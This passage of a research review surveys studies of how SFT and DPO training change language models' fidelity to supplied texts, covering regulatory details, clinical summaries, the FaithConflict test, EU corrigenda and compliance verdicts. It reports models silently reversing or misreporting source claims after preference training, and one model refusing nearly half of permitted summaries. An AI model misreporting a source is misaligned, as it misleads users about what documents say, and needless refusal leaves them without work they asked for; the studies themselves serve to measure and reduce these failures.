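| Threshold | At most 70 MPa | At most 75 MPa |
| Unit | 70 MPa | 70 bar |
| Scope | Stationary storage | All storage systems |
| Obligation level | Operators shall hold a certificate | Operators should hold a certificate |
| Condition | Certificate required above 50 MPa | Certificate required |

Each faulty version sounds reasonable. The unit error, for instance, lowers the limit to a tenth, because 70 megapascals (MPa) equal 700 bar.

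In one test, a facility stored hydrogen at 75 MPa, while the standard in the prompt set a limit of 70 MPa. The untrained model gave the limit as 75 MPa, a number it had copied from the description of the facility, so the facility appeared to comply. After training with DetailDPO, the study's method, the model gave the correct limit, identified the violation and quoted the relevant passages.

The main measure is the Detail Error Rate (DER):

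DER = number of wrong details ÷ total number of details

A requirement has up to five details, one for each kind of error. If a model reports two requirements with five details each, but gets one threshold wrong and drops one condition, its DER is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.20.

Numbers and units must match exactly. For scope, obligation level and conditions, a program accepts a passage if its word overlap with the correct passage gives an F1 of at least 0.8, and people review scores between 0.7 and 0.9. This may be too lenient for long passages. Replacing "shall" with "should" in an eleven-word passage leaves ten words unchanged, which gives an F1 of 0.91, so the program accepts the passage without review. The true error rate for obligations could therefore be higher than reported.

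To make a training pair, the researchers take a correct answer and change one detail. They raise or lower a threshold by 10 to 20 per cent, swap a unit, change the scope, weaken an obligation or drop a condition. DPO then trains the model to prefer the original answer.

This focuses the training because the DPO loss compares the probabilities of the two answers word by word. Take these two sentences:

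- Preferred: "Storage pressure shall not exceed 70 MPa."
- Rejected: "Storage pressure shall not exceed 75 MPa."

Up to "exceed", both sentences have the same words in the same context, so their contributions to the comparison cancel out. The contributions differ at the number. "MPa" appears in both sentences, and the different number before it should make only a small difference. To lower the loss, the model has to make "70" more likely relative to "75" after reading this regulation. If someone had written the rejected answer from scratch, the model could also lower the loss by learning to prefer a certain length, tone or number of citations.

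Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the signal concentrates on the changed words. The proof assumes that when several words change, their adjustments do not cancel each other out. They also measured the adjustments in 500 training examples. The average adjustment per word was 3.8 times as large at the changed words as elsewhere, compared with 1.1 times for DPO with randomly generated rejected answers. They estimate that changed words make up only 1 to 5 per cent of a typical regulatory text, so most of the total adjustment may still fall on other words.

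### Error rates after each kind of training

The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B. The financial texts were company filings with the US securities regulator, and the medical texts were clinical guidelines. The models had no extra training on either.

| Training | DER, regulations | Correct compliance judgements | DER, finance | DER, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 65% | 0.26 | 0.24 |
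| SFT | 0.19 | 73% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| RLHF | 0.16 | 75% | Not reported | Not reported |
| DPO with random rejected answers | 0.15 | 77% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| DetailDPO | 0.11 | 82% | 0.15 | 0.14 |

All four methods reduced errors and improved the compliance judgements. We can infer little from the RLHF result about training on human taste, because the study trained its reward model on its own preference data instead of users' votes.

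The choice of algorithm made little difference. Two other preference methods, KTO and SimPO, had error rates of 0.16 and 0.14, close to those of RLHF and DPO. Changing the preference pairs lowered the rate from 0.15 to 0.11. Part of that drop came from an extra reward for quoting the source correctly, but DetailDPO still reached 0.12 without that reward.

DetailDPO reduced all five kinds of error. Threshold errors fell from 0.30 to 0.09 and wrong conditions from 0.26 to 0.10. Wrong obligation levels, which the training was designed to prevent, fell from 0.27 to 0.10, so one in ten was still wrong.

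The error rate also depended on how much text the model had to read. DetailDPO lowered it from 0.22 to 0.08 with one to three documents and from 0.36 to 0.15 with eight to fifteen. The drop was larger for the longer inputs, but about one detail in seven was still wrong. Some of these errors may come from text that exceeded the model's input limit, since the longest inputs had up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the study lists a limit of 32,000.

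The gains in finance and medicine suggest that the model learned to copy details more carefully in general, rather than just memorising facts about hydrogen. Ordinary SFT and DPO also transferred, but less well. In all these tests, the model was given documents and had to produce a structured list of requirements, so the results don't show whether it would keep a condition in a friendly explanation to a patient.

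### The same method with different examples

SFT reduced errors in one study and made citations worse in the other, so the name of a method is a poor guide to its effect. The preference pairs also differed: in the study of financial rules, the preferred and rejected answers could differ in author, length and number of citations as well as in correctness, while those in DetailDPO's pairs differed only in a detail.

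Other legal training studies support this explanation. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used SFT to teach two models to cite Chinese statutes, after correcting the training examples. GPT-4 Turbo drafted answers to about 12,000 questions, a program looked up each cited statute in a database of real laws, and GPT-4 Turbo used the results to revise the drafts. For another 3,883 examples, they took a real provision and generated a question and answer about it.

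In a test of 1,988 questions, a statute counted as correct only if its name, number and content were all right. SFT raised the share of correct statutes from 7.5 to 24.2 per cent for Qwen2 7B and from 6.5 to 26.9 per cent for GLM4 9B. SFT can therefore improve citations when those in the training data are accurate. However, the relevance of Qwen2's statutes fell from 5.63 to 5.18 on a ten-point scale, so SFT does not guarantee that the citations are useful.

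A second stage used a form of DPO in which the rejected answers came from the model itself. After each of three rounds, Hu and colleagues removed questions the model now answered well and trained it on the rest. They also added a reward for reproducing the correct answer, because users often want a provision quoted word for word. GLM4's share of correct statutes rose to 38.4 per cent and its relevance score to 7.03. More than six in ten statutes were still wrong in some respect, which would be unacceptable in legal advice.

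In a medical study, polish and source fidelity moved in opposite directions. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to turn notes about a hospital stay into instructions for the patient. Clinicians who did not know which model had written each summary counted its errors and rated its quality from 1 to 5.

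| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Errors | Coherence | Fluency | Consistency with the notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.08 |
| SFT on clinicians' summaries | 57 | 4.43 | 4.53 | 3.03 |
| DPO on corrected summaries | 15 | 4.28 | 4.05 | 4.40 |

SFT made the summaries read better but nearly doubled the errors. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11 and unsupported medicines from 1 to 8. A likely cause is that the clinicians who wrote the training examples knew more than the notes contained. Their summaries could include a follow-up appointment recorded elsewhere, and a model given only the notes can imitate this only by inventing an appointment. Even well-written human examples are therefore risky to train on when the writer had sources that the model lacks.

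For DPO, a program flagged statements that the notes did not support, and a model revised the summary. The revised summary was the preferred answer and the original was the rejected one. This training halved the errors without making the text less fluent. However, the number of statements that contradicted the notes stayed at 8, more than half of the remaining errors.

Preference pairs that do not target facts have mixed effects. In tests on general questions, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) found that standard DPO often increased invented content. The rate rose from 0.110 to 0.150 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 0.020 to 0.024 for Qwen2 7B. Adding factuality to the preference training lowered the rate, and answers stayed at least as helpful in six of seven models.

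*Empathy by Design* (2025) reports the opposite result for healthcare conversations. DPO on human preferences improved factual consistency by about 7 to 10 per cent, without any specific training on facts. The raters may have preferred answers that were both kind and correct, so that the reward favoured both. This result comes from automatic scores, so it is weaker evidence than the clinicians' counts, but it adds to the evidence that training for a pleasant manner need not reduce accuracy.

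### Limits of the evidence

Most of these models are small. *TrueBrief* (2026) found that in summarisation DPO's advantage over standard fine-tuning was largest for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and shrank as models grew. DetailDPO did lower the error rate of a 72-billion-parameter model from 0.14 to 0.06, but the study reports no SFT or ordinary DPO result at that size, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the one-detail pairs. The commercial models used for comparison, GPT-4o at 0.16 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.18, date from 2024 and have since been surpassed by newer ones.

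The tests also closely resembled the training. Rakhmasari and colleagues used the same three judges to select training answers and to score the final models, so some of SFT's gain may reflect those judges' preferences. In the DetailDPO study, no test document appeared in training, but both sets came from the same sources, and the same five kinds of error were counted in each. An answer with a correct threshold could still give the wrong effective date or combine two rules incorrectly.

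DetailDPO has 322 documents, of which 150 are synthetic. Liu and colleagues also reconstructed some of the 65 Chinese standards from public descriptions because they could not get the full text. The 70 MPa limit comes from their version of one of these standards, so it works as an illustration but may not match Chinese law. Reconstructed text can still be used to test whether a model copies accurately from a supplied text, but it is less representative of real legislation, which has more exceptions and cross-references.

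Neither of the two main studies measured refusal. The financial prompt told models to admit when they could not identify a provision, but the results do not show how often they did. SFT may have added citations partly by making such admissions rarer. The Detail Error Rate also does not distinguish details a model leaves blank because it is unsure from details it gets wrong.

Some smaller studies measured how training affects refusals. In *MedTrust-RAG* (2025), DPO generally beat SFT and the untrained model on biomedical questions, with fewer needless refusals and other errors. In *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to answer Australian legal questions when it had the right passage and to refuse when it had the wrong one. Training made the model's refusals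 more selective, reducing them from 53.2 to 1.5 per cent with the right passage and raising them from 87.3 to 99.3 per cent with the wrong one.

The wrong passages came from randomly chosen, unrelated documents, which makes them easy to recognise. A real search is more likely to return an outdated version of the right rule or a similar rule for a different kind of firm. Maniyar and colleagues also tested the model with passages from an actual search, but reported only how closely its answers resembled the reference answers. That score rose from 0.848 to 0.866 with better search and DPO together. It doesn't measure whether the model refused at the right times, or whether its answers kept the word "shall" where the judgment used it.

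## How safety and preference training alter reports of a source

The tests on regulations and hospital notes used text that models had little reason to dispute. Other sources contain claims that a model has learned to treat as false or harmful, such as a patient's mistaken belief about a vaccine or a discriminatory remark in a court judgment. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chat models report such claims accurately. The models often changed the claim, sometimes to its opposite, and did so much more often after preference training.

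### Paired documents and the FaithGap

The test set, FaithConflict, contains 940 pairs of documents. The documents in a pair differ only in the claim they make. Both use the same template, an announcement of about 264 words that presents the claim as the conclusion of a large study at many institutions. In one pair, for example, one document states that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other states that they should sleep on their stomachs. The document that agrees with what models have learned is called "confirming", and the other is called "opposing".

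The pairs consist of 386 on safety topics, 248 on facts and mathematics, and 306 on contested questions such as immigration policy, where models should have no firm belief. Most of the safety pairs (282) are about stereotypes of groups of people, with another 52 on health and 52 on scientific misinformation.

Each model was asked to summarise every document in one sentence. A judge model then gave each summary one of eight labels. Two count as faithful: a plain report of the claim, and a report followed by a separate disclaimer. The other six are hedging, loaded words such as "falsely", an appended correction, treating the document as fiction, refusal, and silent reversal, where the summary gives the opposite of the source's claim with no sign of the change. For all 100 outputs in a sample, the judge's decision on whether the summary was faithful matched that of the majority of five human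 annotators.

The main measure is the FaithGap:

FaithGap = faithful share for confirming documents − faithful share for opposing documents

After DPO, Tülu 3 70B faithfully summarised 909 of the 940 confirming documents (96.7 per cent) but only 616 of the opposing ones (65.5 per cent). Its FaithGap, the difference between these two rates, was 31.2 percentage points. Taking the difference removes errors that the model would make regardless of the claim.

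Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 models, counting different training stages of the same model separately. All had a positive gap, from 3.8 points for a version of Tülu 3 8B trained only with SFT and without safety data to 32.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap averaged 30.7 points on safety topics, 16.8 on facts and mathematics, and close to zero on contested questions.

In all five families of open models, the larger finished model had the larger gap. Llama 3.1's gap rose from 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters to 26.1 at 70 billion. Size does not fully explain the gap, since the far larger DeepSeek-V3 had a gap of 15.8 points, and Tülu 3's 70B version had a slightly smaller gap than its 8B version before preference training.

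### Growth during preference training

For four models, the developers had released versions from each stage of post-training.

| FaithGap (percentage points) | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled at the DPO stage in every case, and RLVR removed little of it. The study does not report FaithGap for base models, so some of the gap after SFT may have existed before post-training began.

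A second test on Olmo 3 7B does include the base model. Zahraei and colleagues took a fixed set of faithful and unfaithful summaries and measured how strongly each version of the model favoured the faithful ones. Post-training weakened this preference only on safety topics, where it dipped at the DPO stage and ended below the base model's level. On other topics it ended above that level.

DPO also changed the kind of error. After SFT, Tülu 3 70B summarised 90.9 per cent of opposing documents on safety topics faithfully and silently reversed 6.2 per cent. After DPO, it summarised 36.3 per cent faithfully and silently reversed 46.9 per cent, while hedging rose only from 2.3 to 4.9 per cent.

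A summary by GPT-4o shows why reversals are hard to notice. The document claimed that nuclear radiation always causes immediate death at any dose. GPT-4o was told to report only what the document stated, but it wrote that an international study had found consistent evidence "refuting" this claim. The summary is right about radiation but misreports the document, so a reader would think the study was sound.

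The rate of silent reversal depends heavily on the prompt. The 46.9 per cent figure comes from runs with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant".

| Prompt for Tülu 3 70B after DPO | Silent reversals on safety topics |
|---|---|
| Summarise, with the system prompt | 46.9% |
| Summarise, without it | 27.2% |
| Reason first, with the system prompt | 22.3% |
| Reason first, without it | 1.8% |

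The model used loaded words in about 7 per cent of its direct summaries with the system prompt and 17 per cent without it. Removing the prompt changed its overall FaithGap only slightly, from 31.2 to 27.9 points. The model therefore departed from the source to a similar degree in both cases, but the short and apparently harmless prompt affected whether a reader could see it.

Asking models to reason before summarising widened the gap in 17 of the 22 models, so it is not a general remedy. Llama 3.1 70B's gap rose from 26.1 to 40.7 points. The reasoning also may not reveal the change, since GPT-4o's reasoning often described the document's structure without mentioning that the summary would depart from the document.

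The effect of DPO also depends on the task. When models had to say what the study concluded, Tülu 3 8B's gap fell from 26.3 points after SFT to 23.2 after DPO, while the 70B version's rose from 13.0 to 35.1. When they had to choose whether the document supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, the 70B version's gap was already 34.1 points after SFT and rose only to 37.5 after DPO. Some of the 70B version's problem was therefore present before DPO but did not show up in its summaries.

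Asking for the conclusion in the document's own words reduced the 70B DPO version's gap to 2.5 points. This would be an easy precaution for regulated text, where users often need the exact wording anyway. But it did not work for every model; Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a 45.4-point gap on the same task.

### Safety data or preference data?

To test whether safety training causes the gap, Zahraei and colleagues started from the base model Llama 3.1 8B and ran the SFT and DPO stages of the Tülu 3 recipe twice. One run used all the data. For the other, they removed examples in which a judge model had found safety behaviour, such as refusals, warnings or softened wording, and repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same.

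| FaithGap (percentage points) | Safety topics | Facts and mathematics | Contested questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| SFT, safety data removed | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| DPO, safety data removed | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

At the DPO stage, removing the safety data narrowed the gap on safety topics by 7.5 points. But the gap on facts and mathematics widened by 4.2 points, so the overall gap hardly changed.

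Safety training seems to play a smaller role in unfaithfulness on safety topics than Zahraei and colleagues claim when they call it a primary driver. About four-fifths of the faithfulness gap on those topics (32.9 of 40.4 points) remained when the safety data was filtered out. The filter does seem to have worked, since the model's average score on a set of safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4. Most of the gap probably comes from something else, such as the remaining preference data or what the base model had already learned.

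They attribute the effect of DPO to preference pairs that mark faithful summaries of objectionable sources as the worse answer under a "harmless and helpful" criterion. But the published recipe did not include harmlessness as a criterion. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the developers' technical report, GPT-4o scored answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and the answer with the highest average became the preferred one. Scoring for truthfulness could have a similar effect if GPT-4o marked down an accurate summary because the claim in it was false, but nobody has checked how often this happened.

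Olmo 3's data make the explanation even less likely. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one part of the preference data that pairs answers from a large and a very small Qwen3 model and always treats the large model's answer as better. No rater applies a harmlessness criterion to these pairs, yet Olmo 3's gap also grew at the DPO stage. The pairs train a model to resemble a stronger one, and that might include learning a habit of correcting sources.

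Zahraei and colleagues also acknowledge that their study can't separate the effect of DPO from the effect of its training data. A different algorithm might have learned the same behaviour from the same pairs. That would fit the experiments on regulatory details, where changing the pairs mattered more than changing the algorithm.

Zahraei and colleagues then looked for the cause in the Tülu 3 reward model. They used fixed templates to write a faithful and an unfaithful response to each opposing document, and compared the reward model's scores for the two.

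| Topic | Pairs in which the faithful response scored higher |
|---|---|
| Contested questions | 97.4% |
| Safety topics, all | 78.6% |
| Health misinformation only | 50.0% |
| Facts and mathematics, all | 78.0% |
| False everyday or scientific facts only | 23.1% |

The reward model favoured faithful responses in most groups, but it did no better than chance on health claims and favoured unfaithful responses on plain factual errors. Using it to train a model for medical summaries would not consistently reward accurate reporting of false health claims.

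These scores are weak evidence about why the gap grew at Tülu 3's DPO stage, because DPO does not use a reward model. The scores also don't match the chat model's behaviour. They favoured faithfulness far more on stereotypes than on plain facts, yet the finished Tülu 3 8B faithfully summarised only 50.0 per cent of the opposing documents about stereotypes, compared with 67.3 per cent of those about facts.

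The result also depends on how the responses are written. When Zahraei and colleagues used real model outputs instead of templates, the reward model scored the unfaithful responses slightly higher on safety topics, though the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that fluent corrections earned high scores for their quality. If so, writing quality outweighed source fidelity, but the comparison did not control for writing quality.

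### An instruction, new preference pairs and an internal edit

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to report only what the document states, without adding knowledge, opinion or judgement. Zahraei and colleagues tried this on 15 models, and faithfulness on opposing documents rose by a median of 8.8 points. GPT-4o went from 78.6 to 96.1 per cent faithful and DeepSeek-V3 from 83.2 to 97.0, so the instruction removed most of the unfaithful reporting in some models.

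They count five models as harmed, but one of these did not change and another lost only 0.3 points. The clear losses were 2.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.2 for Tülu 3 8B and 6.6 for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma's loss came from documents about stereotypes, where the share of its summaries that were faithful fell from 86.9 to 60.6 per cent. Many of its earlier summaries had reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction ruled out both disclaimers and corrections, but in many cases the model did not switch to a plain report.

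A better instruction might ask for a faithful report first and allow a clearly separate note afterwards. The study did not test this wording.

The second remedy changes the training. Zahraei and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and reran DPO on 1,119 pairs of answers, preferring a faithful summary of an opposing document over an unfaithful one. The resulting model had a FaithGap of 10.7 points, about half the 21.6 points of the standard DPO version under the same prompt.

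Training aimed directly at faithfulness reduced faithfulness less than standard DPO did, but it did not improve on the SFT model. Before any DPO, the gap was only 6.3 points, and the model summarised 88.4 per cent of opposing documents faithfully. After DPO on the new pairs, it summarised 86.7 per cent faithfully.

The standard recipe also used about 271,000 pairs, compared with 1,119 in the new run. Training on so few pairs might change the model less whatever they contained, so some of the benefit could come from leaving out the ordinary preference data. Zahraei and colleagues did not measure what the new version lost in general ability or safety. The experiment shows that DPO can produce a smaller gap than Tülu 3's, but leaves open whether a developer can avoid the gap and keep the other benefits of preference training.

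The third remedy edits the model's internal activity while it runs. In Gemma 3 27B, the difference in activity between opposing and confirming versions of a document lay mostly along one direction. Removing that direction corrected 11 of 12 unfaithful summaries and spoiled one of 18 faithful ones. Zahraei and colleagues selected these 30 cases by hand, so the success rate is weak evidence of how well the remedy would work on other documents.

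In a test on 100 documents, pushing the model's internal activity along a similar direction raised the share of faithful outputs from 76 to 93 per cent. The benefit disappeared when the push was about twice the best strength. One end of the direction corresponded to words such as "according" and the other to words such as "despite" and "unfortunately", so the direction seems to separate reporting a source from distancing oneself from it. The method requires access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial systems do not have.

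### What counts as unfaithful

FaithGap counts six kinds of departure from the source as equally bad, though they affect readers very differently. This table covers the opposing documents on safety topics.

| Model | Faithful, with or without a disclaimer | Hedged, labelled, corrected or treated as fiction | Refused | Silently reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B after SFT | 90.9% | 2.9% | 0% | 6.2% |
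| Tülu 3 70B after DPO | 36.3% | 16.8% | 0% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 23.9% | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0% | 10.1% | 46.6% | 1.3% |

Claude has the largest overall FaithGap of any model in the study, but it almost never silently reversed a claim. It mostly declined to summarise the document (policy refusal), which is unhelpful to someone who needs the summary but doesn't give them a false belief about the source. Tülu 3 has almost as large a gap after DPO, and it often misleads readers about what the source says.

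The rule for hedging is also strict. The judge must count a summary as hedged if it replaces "confirmed" with "claims" or adds a phrase such as "according to the document". The added phrase misreports nothing, and lawyers and journalists use similar ones to show whose claim they are repeating. Replacing "confirmed" with "claims" does change the meaning, much as turning "shall" into "should" does, but the reader still learns which conclusion the document reached.

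The documents are also fake research announcements. When Claude reasoned before summarising, it often described them as fabricated or misleading, and it faithfully summarised only 10.3 per cent of opposing documents and 42.4 per cent of confirming ones. Claude failed to follow the instruction, but its suspicion was correct. It might behave differently with a genuine document that had named authors, data and a publisher.

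Real documents produced different errors from the invented announcements. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. With the direct prompt, between 37.2 and 45.7 per cent of the summaries were unfaithful, but most of these were hedged. Only 2 of 4,592 responses, counting those with and without reasoning, were silent reversals. The posts averaged 38 words and made their claims less forcefully than the announcements, which may explain why silent reversals were so rare.

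Because the posts had no confirming versions, these rates do not establish a lower limit on how often training causes unfaithfulness, although Zahraei and colleagues treat them as one. A model might write "the user claims" about any Reddit post, including an accurate one.

### Disagreement over neutral facts

The 16.8-point gap on facts and mathematics suggests that models override sources even when safety is not at stake. Studies of neutral facts differ on how common this is.

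Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, from three families, with their instruction-tuned versions. When the prompt contained one short false sentence, such as one stating that Lionel Messi plays basketball, the base models followed it 65 to 87 per cent of the time and the tuned models 22 to 37 per cent. When the same falsehood was in a longer, coherent passage, the base models followed it at least 98 per cent of the time and the tuned models 88 to 99 per cent.

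Post-training can therefore make models rely more on their stored knowledge, but a coherent document largely cancels the effect, at least in small models completing a simple fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) also found that four of five models followed a single source 94 to 100 per cent of the time, regardless of their confidence in a different answer. The documents in FaithConflict were coherent too, so its larger gaps probably come more from the task or the subject. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise found that conflicts between a source and a model's stored knowledge do little harm in tasks that need little of that knowledge, but much more in tasks that depend on it.

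Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, found that nine open models reported false data almost as faithfully as true data. The models turned structured data about Czech and Slovak topics into sentences. On a faithfulness scale from 1 to 5, the average score was 4.49 for true data and 4.44 for data with false names, dates or places. Telling the models to treat the data as authoritative made almost no difference.

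The models may have had little prior knowledge that conflicted with the data, since even the best one could tell true, false and fictional data apart only 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing. They did sometimes give a correct fact instead of the one in the data. For instance, Llama 4 Scout gave the correct year of the Battle of White Mountain, 1620, when the data gave 2013.

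The measured difference between true and false data was more than three times as large with a judge model that agreed less well with human annotators. The FaithConflict judge agreed very well with people, but Zahraei and colleagues note that the 100 outputs they checked all came from one model.

Most regulatory details are probably more like the Czech and Slovak data than like claims about vaccines or ethnic groups. A model is unlikely to have a strong prior about an obscure reporting deadline. The risk may be higher for a well-known limit that changed after the model's training, because the model could restore the old figure, as Llama 4 Scout restored 1620.

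### Reporting a claim and disagreeing with it

Models are sometimes right to correct a source. Zahraei and colleagues limit their criticism to cases where the user asks what a document says. If a user asks whether to drink bleach, the model should warn them, even if a document in the prompt recommends it. Many real requests combine reporting and advice, since someone who asks for a summary of a medicine leaflet may well act on it.

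A model can report a source faithfully and still protect the user by adding a separate disclaimer. Suppose the manufacturer of the invented medicine Dolvarin has lowered its dose limits since the leaflet was written. A model that knows this could answer, "The leaflet allows 8 tablets in 24 hours, or 4 if you weigh less than 50 kg. The manufacturer has since lowered these limits, so check the current leaflet." If the model is wrong about the change, the user still has the leaflet's actual limits and can check the disclaimer against the current leaflet.

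Some models already report a source's claim and then disagree with it. Gemma 3 27B added a separate disclaimer to 24.4 per cent of its summaries of opposing documents on safety topics. Training could reward this directly, using preference pairs in which the better answer reports the claim and then disagrees, and the worse one changes the claim. Graders would need the source to tell the two apart, because an answer that silently reverses the claim can look accurate.

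Zahraei and colleagues say silent changes would matter in clinical notes and legal documents, but they tested neither. The concern is plausible for some of this material. A doctor may need to know that a patient stopped taking a medicine because of a false belief about it. A summary of a discrimination case may have to repeat the offensive remark. However, notes and judgments usually attribute such statements to a person, whereas the test documents presented them as research findings. Attribution may make it easier for a model to report a claim without seeming to endorse it, in which case the rates from FaithConflict would be too high for these documents.

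## Audits of released systems on regulated questions

The training experiments mostly used small models, and the FaithConflict documents were invented. Audits test models and products that people can already use, though auditors differ widely in what they count as an error.

### Errors that the EU has corrected

When the European Union finds a mistake in a published act, it issues a corrigendum, a notice that gives the correct wording. The original publication stays unchanged, so a collection of legal texts can reproduce the mistake for years. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked one collection used to train language models and found that 1,989 of 2,082 passages with official corrections still had the wrong wording. One of these passages, in the French version of a directive, gives the minimum period for keeping certain records as one year instead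 of two.

In October 2026 Gracia asked five open-weight models 59 questions about serious corrections. The right answer depended on the corrigendum, but the models had no documents to consult.

| Answer | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Corrected version | 70 |
| Original, erroneous version | 57 |
| Neither version | 167 |
| "I don't know" | 1 |

Of the 127 answers that committed to one version, 45 per cent gave the erroneous one. The uncertainty is large (31 to 60 per cent), but the estimate is close to the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. Under the scoring rule described earlier, with a penalty of 3 points per error, these answers would score 70 − 3 × 57 = −101 points, while abstaining on all of them would score 0.

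Larger models did not do visibly better. The erroneous share was 37 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and 50 per cent for Qwen3 235B, the largest model tested. On three questions, all five models gave the erroneous version. For example, they all answered that a safety test for food-contact plastics was optional, as in the original regulation, although the corrigendum makes it mandatory. Errors were more common for corrections to a rule's scope (53 per cent) than for other corrections (32 per cent), but Gracia considers the classification most debatable for scope.

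A second experiment suggests that the models lacked information about which version applied. Gracia showed them both versions of each passage and asked which was correct. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53 per cent of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage was dated and labelled as the original or the corrigendum, those four models chose correctly 99 to 100 per cent of the time. A company that supplies legal texts to a chat model could therefore avoid many of these errors by dating and labelling the texts.

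The single "I don't know" is weak evidence that models learn to guess. Gracia's short prompt pushed the models to answer. The test also had no questions about passages that were never corrected, so we don't know how often the models would get an ordinary legal question wrong. Another language model, Claude, wrote the questions and graded the answers, and a law student reviewed only a few examples. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops knowledge tools for businesses.

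The training data may not be the cause either. Gracia compared a model trained on legal texts, including the uncorrected collection, with its base model. The legal model favoured the erroneous wording in 53.0 per cent of pairs and the base model in 54.6 per cent, so the extra legal training did not make the errors more likely.

### Compliance verdicts and the supplied rule

Companies also use models to judge whether a described action complies with a rule. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) asked whether these verdicts depend on the rule in the prompt. They tested five models on 3,946 cases from 20 areas, including data protection, finance and cybersecurity, and took the correct verdicts from regulatory enforcement texts. Four general-purpose chat models were right in 90 to 92 per cent of cases.

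The researchers then kept each case the same and changed the rule in three ways:

- they deleted it;
- they swapped it for a rule from a different area;
- they negated its obligations, turning "must" into "must not" and "shall" into "shall not".

Their measure, Output Compliance Sensitivity (OCS), is the share of verdicts that change:

OCS = number of changed verdicts ÷ number of verdicts compared

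If deleting the rule changes 12 verdicts out of 200, the OCS for deletion is 0.06. A model that ignored the rule completely would score 0. The measure needs no answer key because it only compares a model's verdicts with each other.

| Model | Rule deleted | Rule swapped | Obligations negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.052 | 0.118 | 0.135 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 | 0.079 | 0.060 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.061 | 0.095 | 0.084 |
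| Mistral 7B | 0.076 | 0.103 | 0.065 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.009 |

Sadhu and colleagues adapted Llama Guard, a safety filter, to this task. It answered "compliant" almost every time and was right in only 51 per cent of cases, so its low sensitivity mostly shows that it was the wrong tool.

The low scores of the four chat models can be explained by clues in the cases, which is less alarming than neglect of the rules. For example, if a case describes a company that sold its customers' medical records without telling them, a model can recognise a violation without reading any rule. Accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of the original when the rule was missing, so most cases must contain enough clues to settle the verdict.

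Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where a model was right with the rule and wrong without it. Each chat model had only 94 to 187 such cases. Swapping the rule changed 73 to 100 per cent of these verdicts, depending on the model, which they take as evidence that models follow the rule when it matters. Part of this result follows from how they selected the cases, since swapping the rule removes the correct one, and the models had already got these cases wrong without it.

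The negation test is more revealing because it reverses the duty but keeps the topic of the rule. A model that applied the new text should often have reversed its verdict, but the chat models did so in at most 13.5 per cent of cases. Sadhu and colleagues did not check which verdicts should legally have changed. Their standard prompt also cut every rule off after 300 characters, so the important clause was sometimes missing.

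The result varies with the material. On contract questions, where the answer depends more closely on the text, Llama 3.3 70B had an OCS of 0.318 and 79 per cent accuracy. Asking the models to quote the relevant clause before giving a verdict did not significantly improve any of them on the cases with the least sensitivity, and it lowered Qwen's accuracy by 2.8 points.

The risk for a company is greatest when a rule changes. A model that recognises typical violations could score 90 per cent on past cases and still give the old verdicts under the new rule. To detect this, the company would need to test the model on cases where the new rule changes the right answer.

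### Omissions and wrong advice in medicine

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured how often medical advice from AI systems could seriously harm a patient. They based 100 cases on questions doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, and added 1,000 variants with changes that should not affect the advice. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. An error counted as severe only if all three rated the potential harm as severe.

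The current version of the study, with tests from May and June 2026, focuses on 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 per cent of cases.

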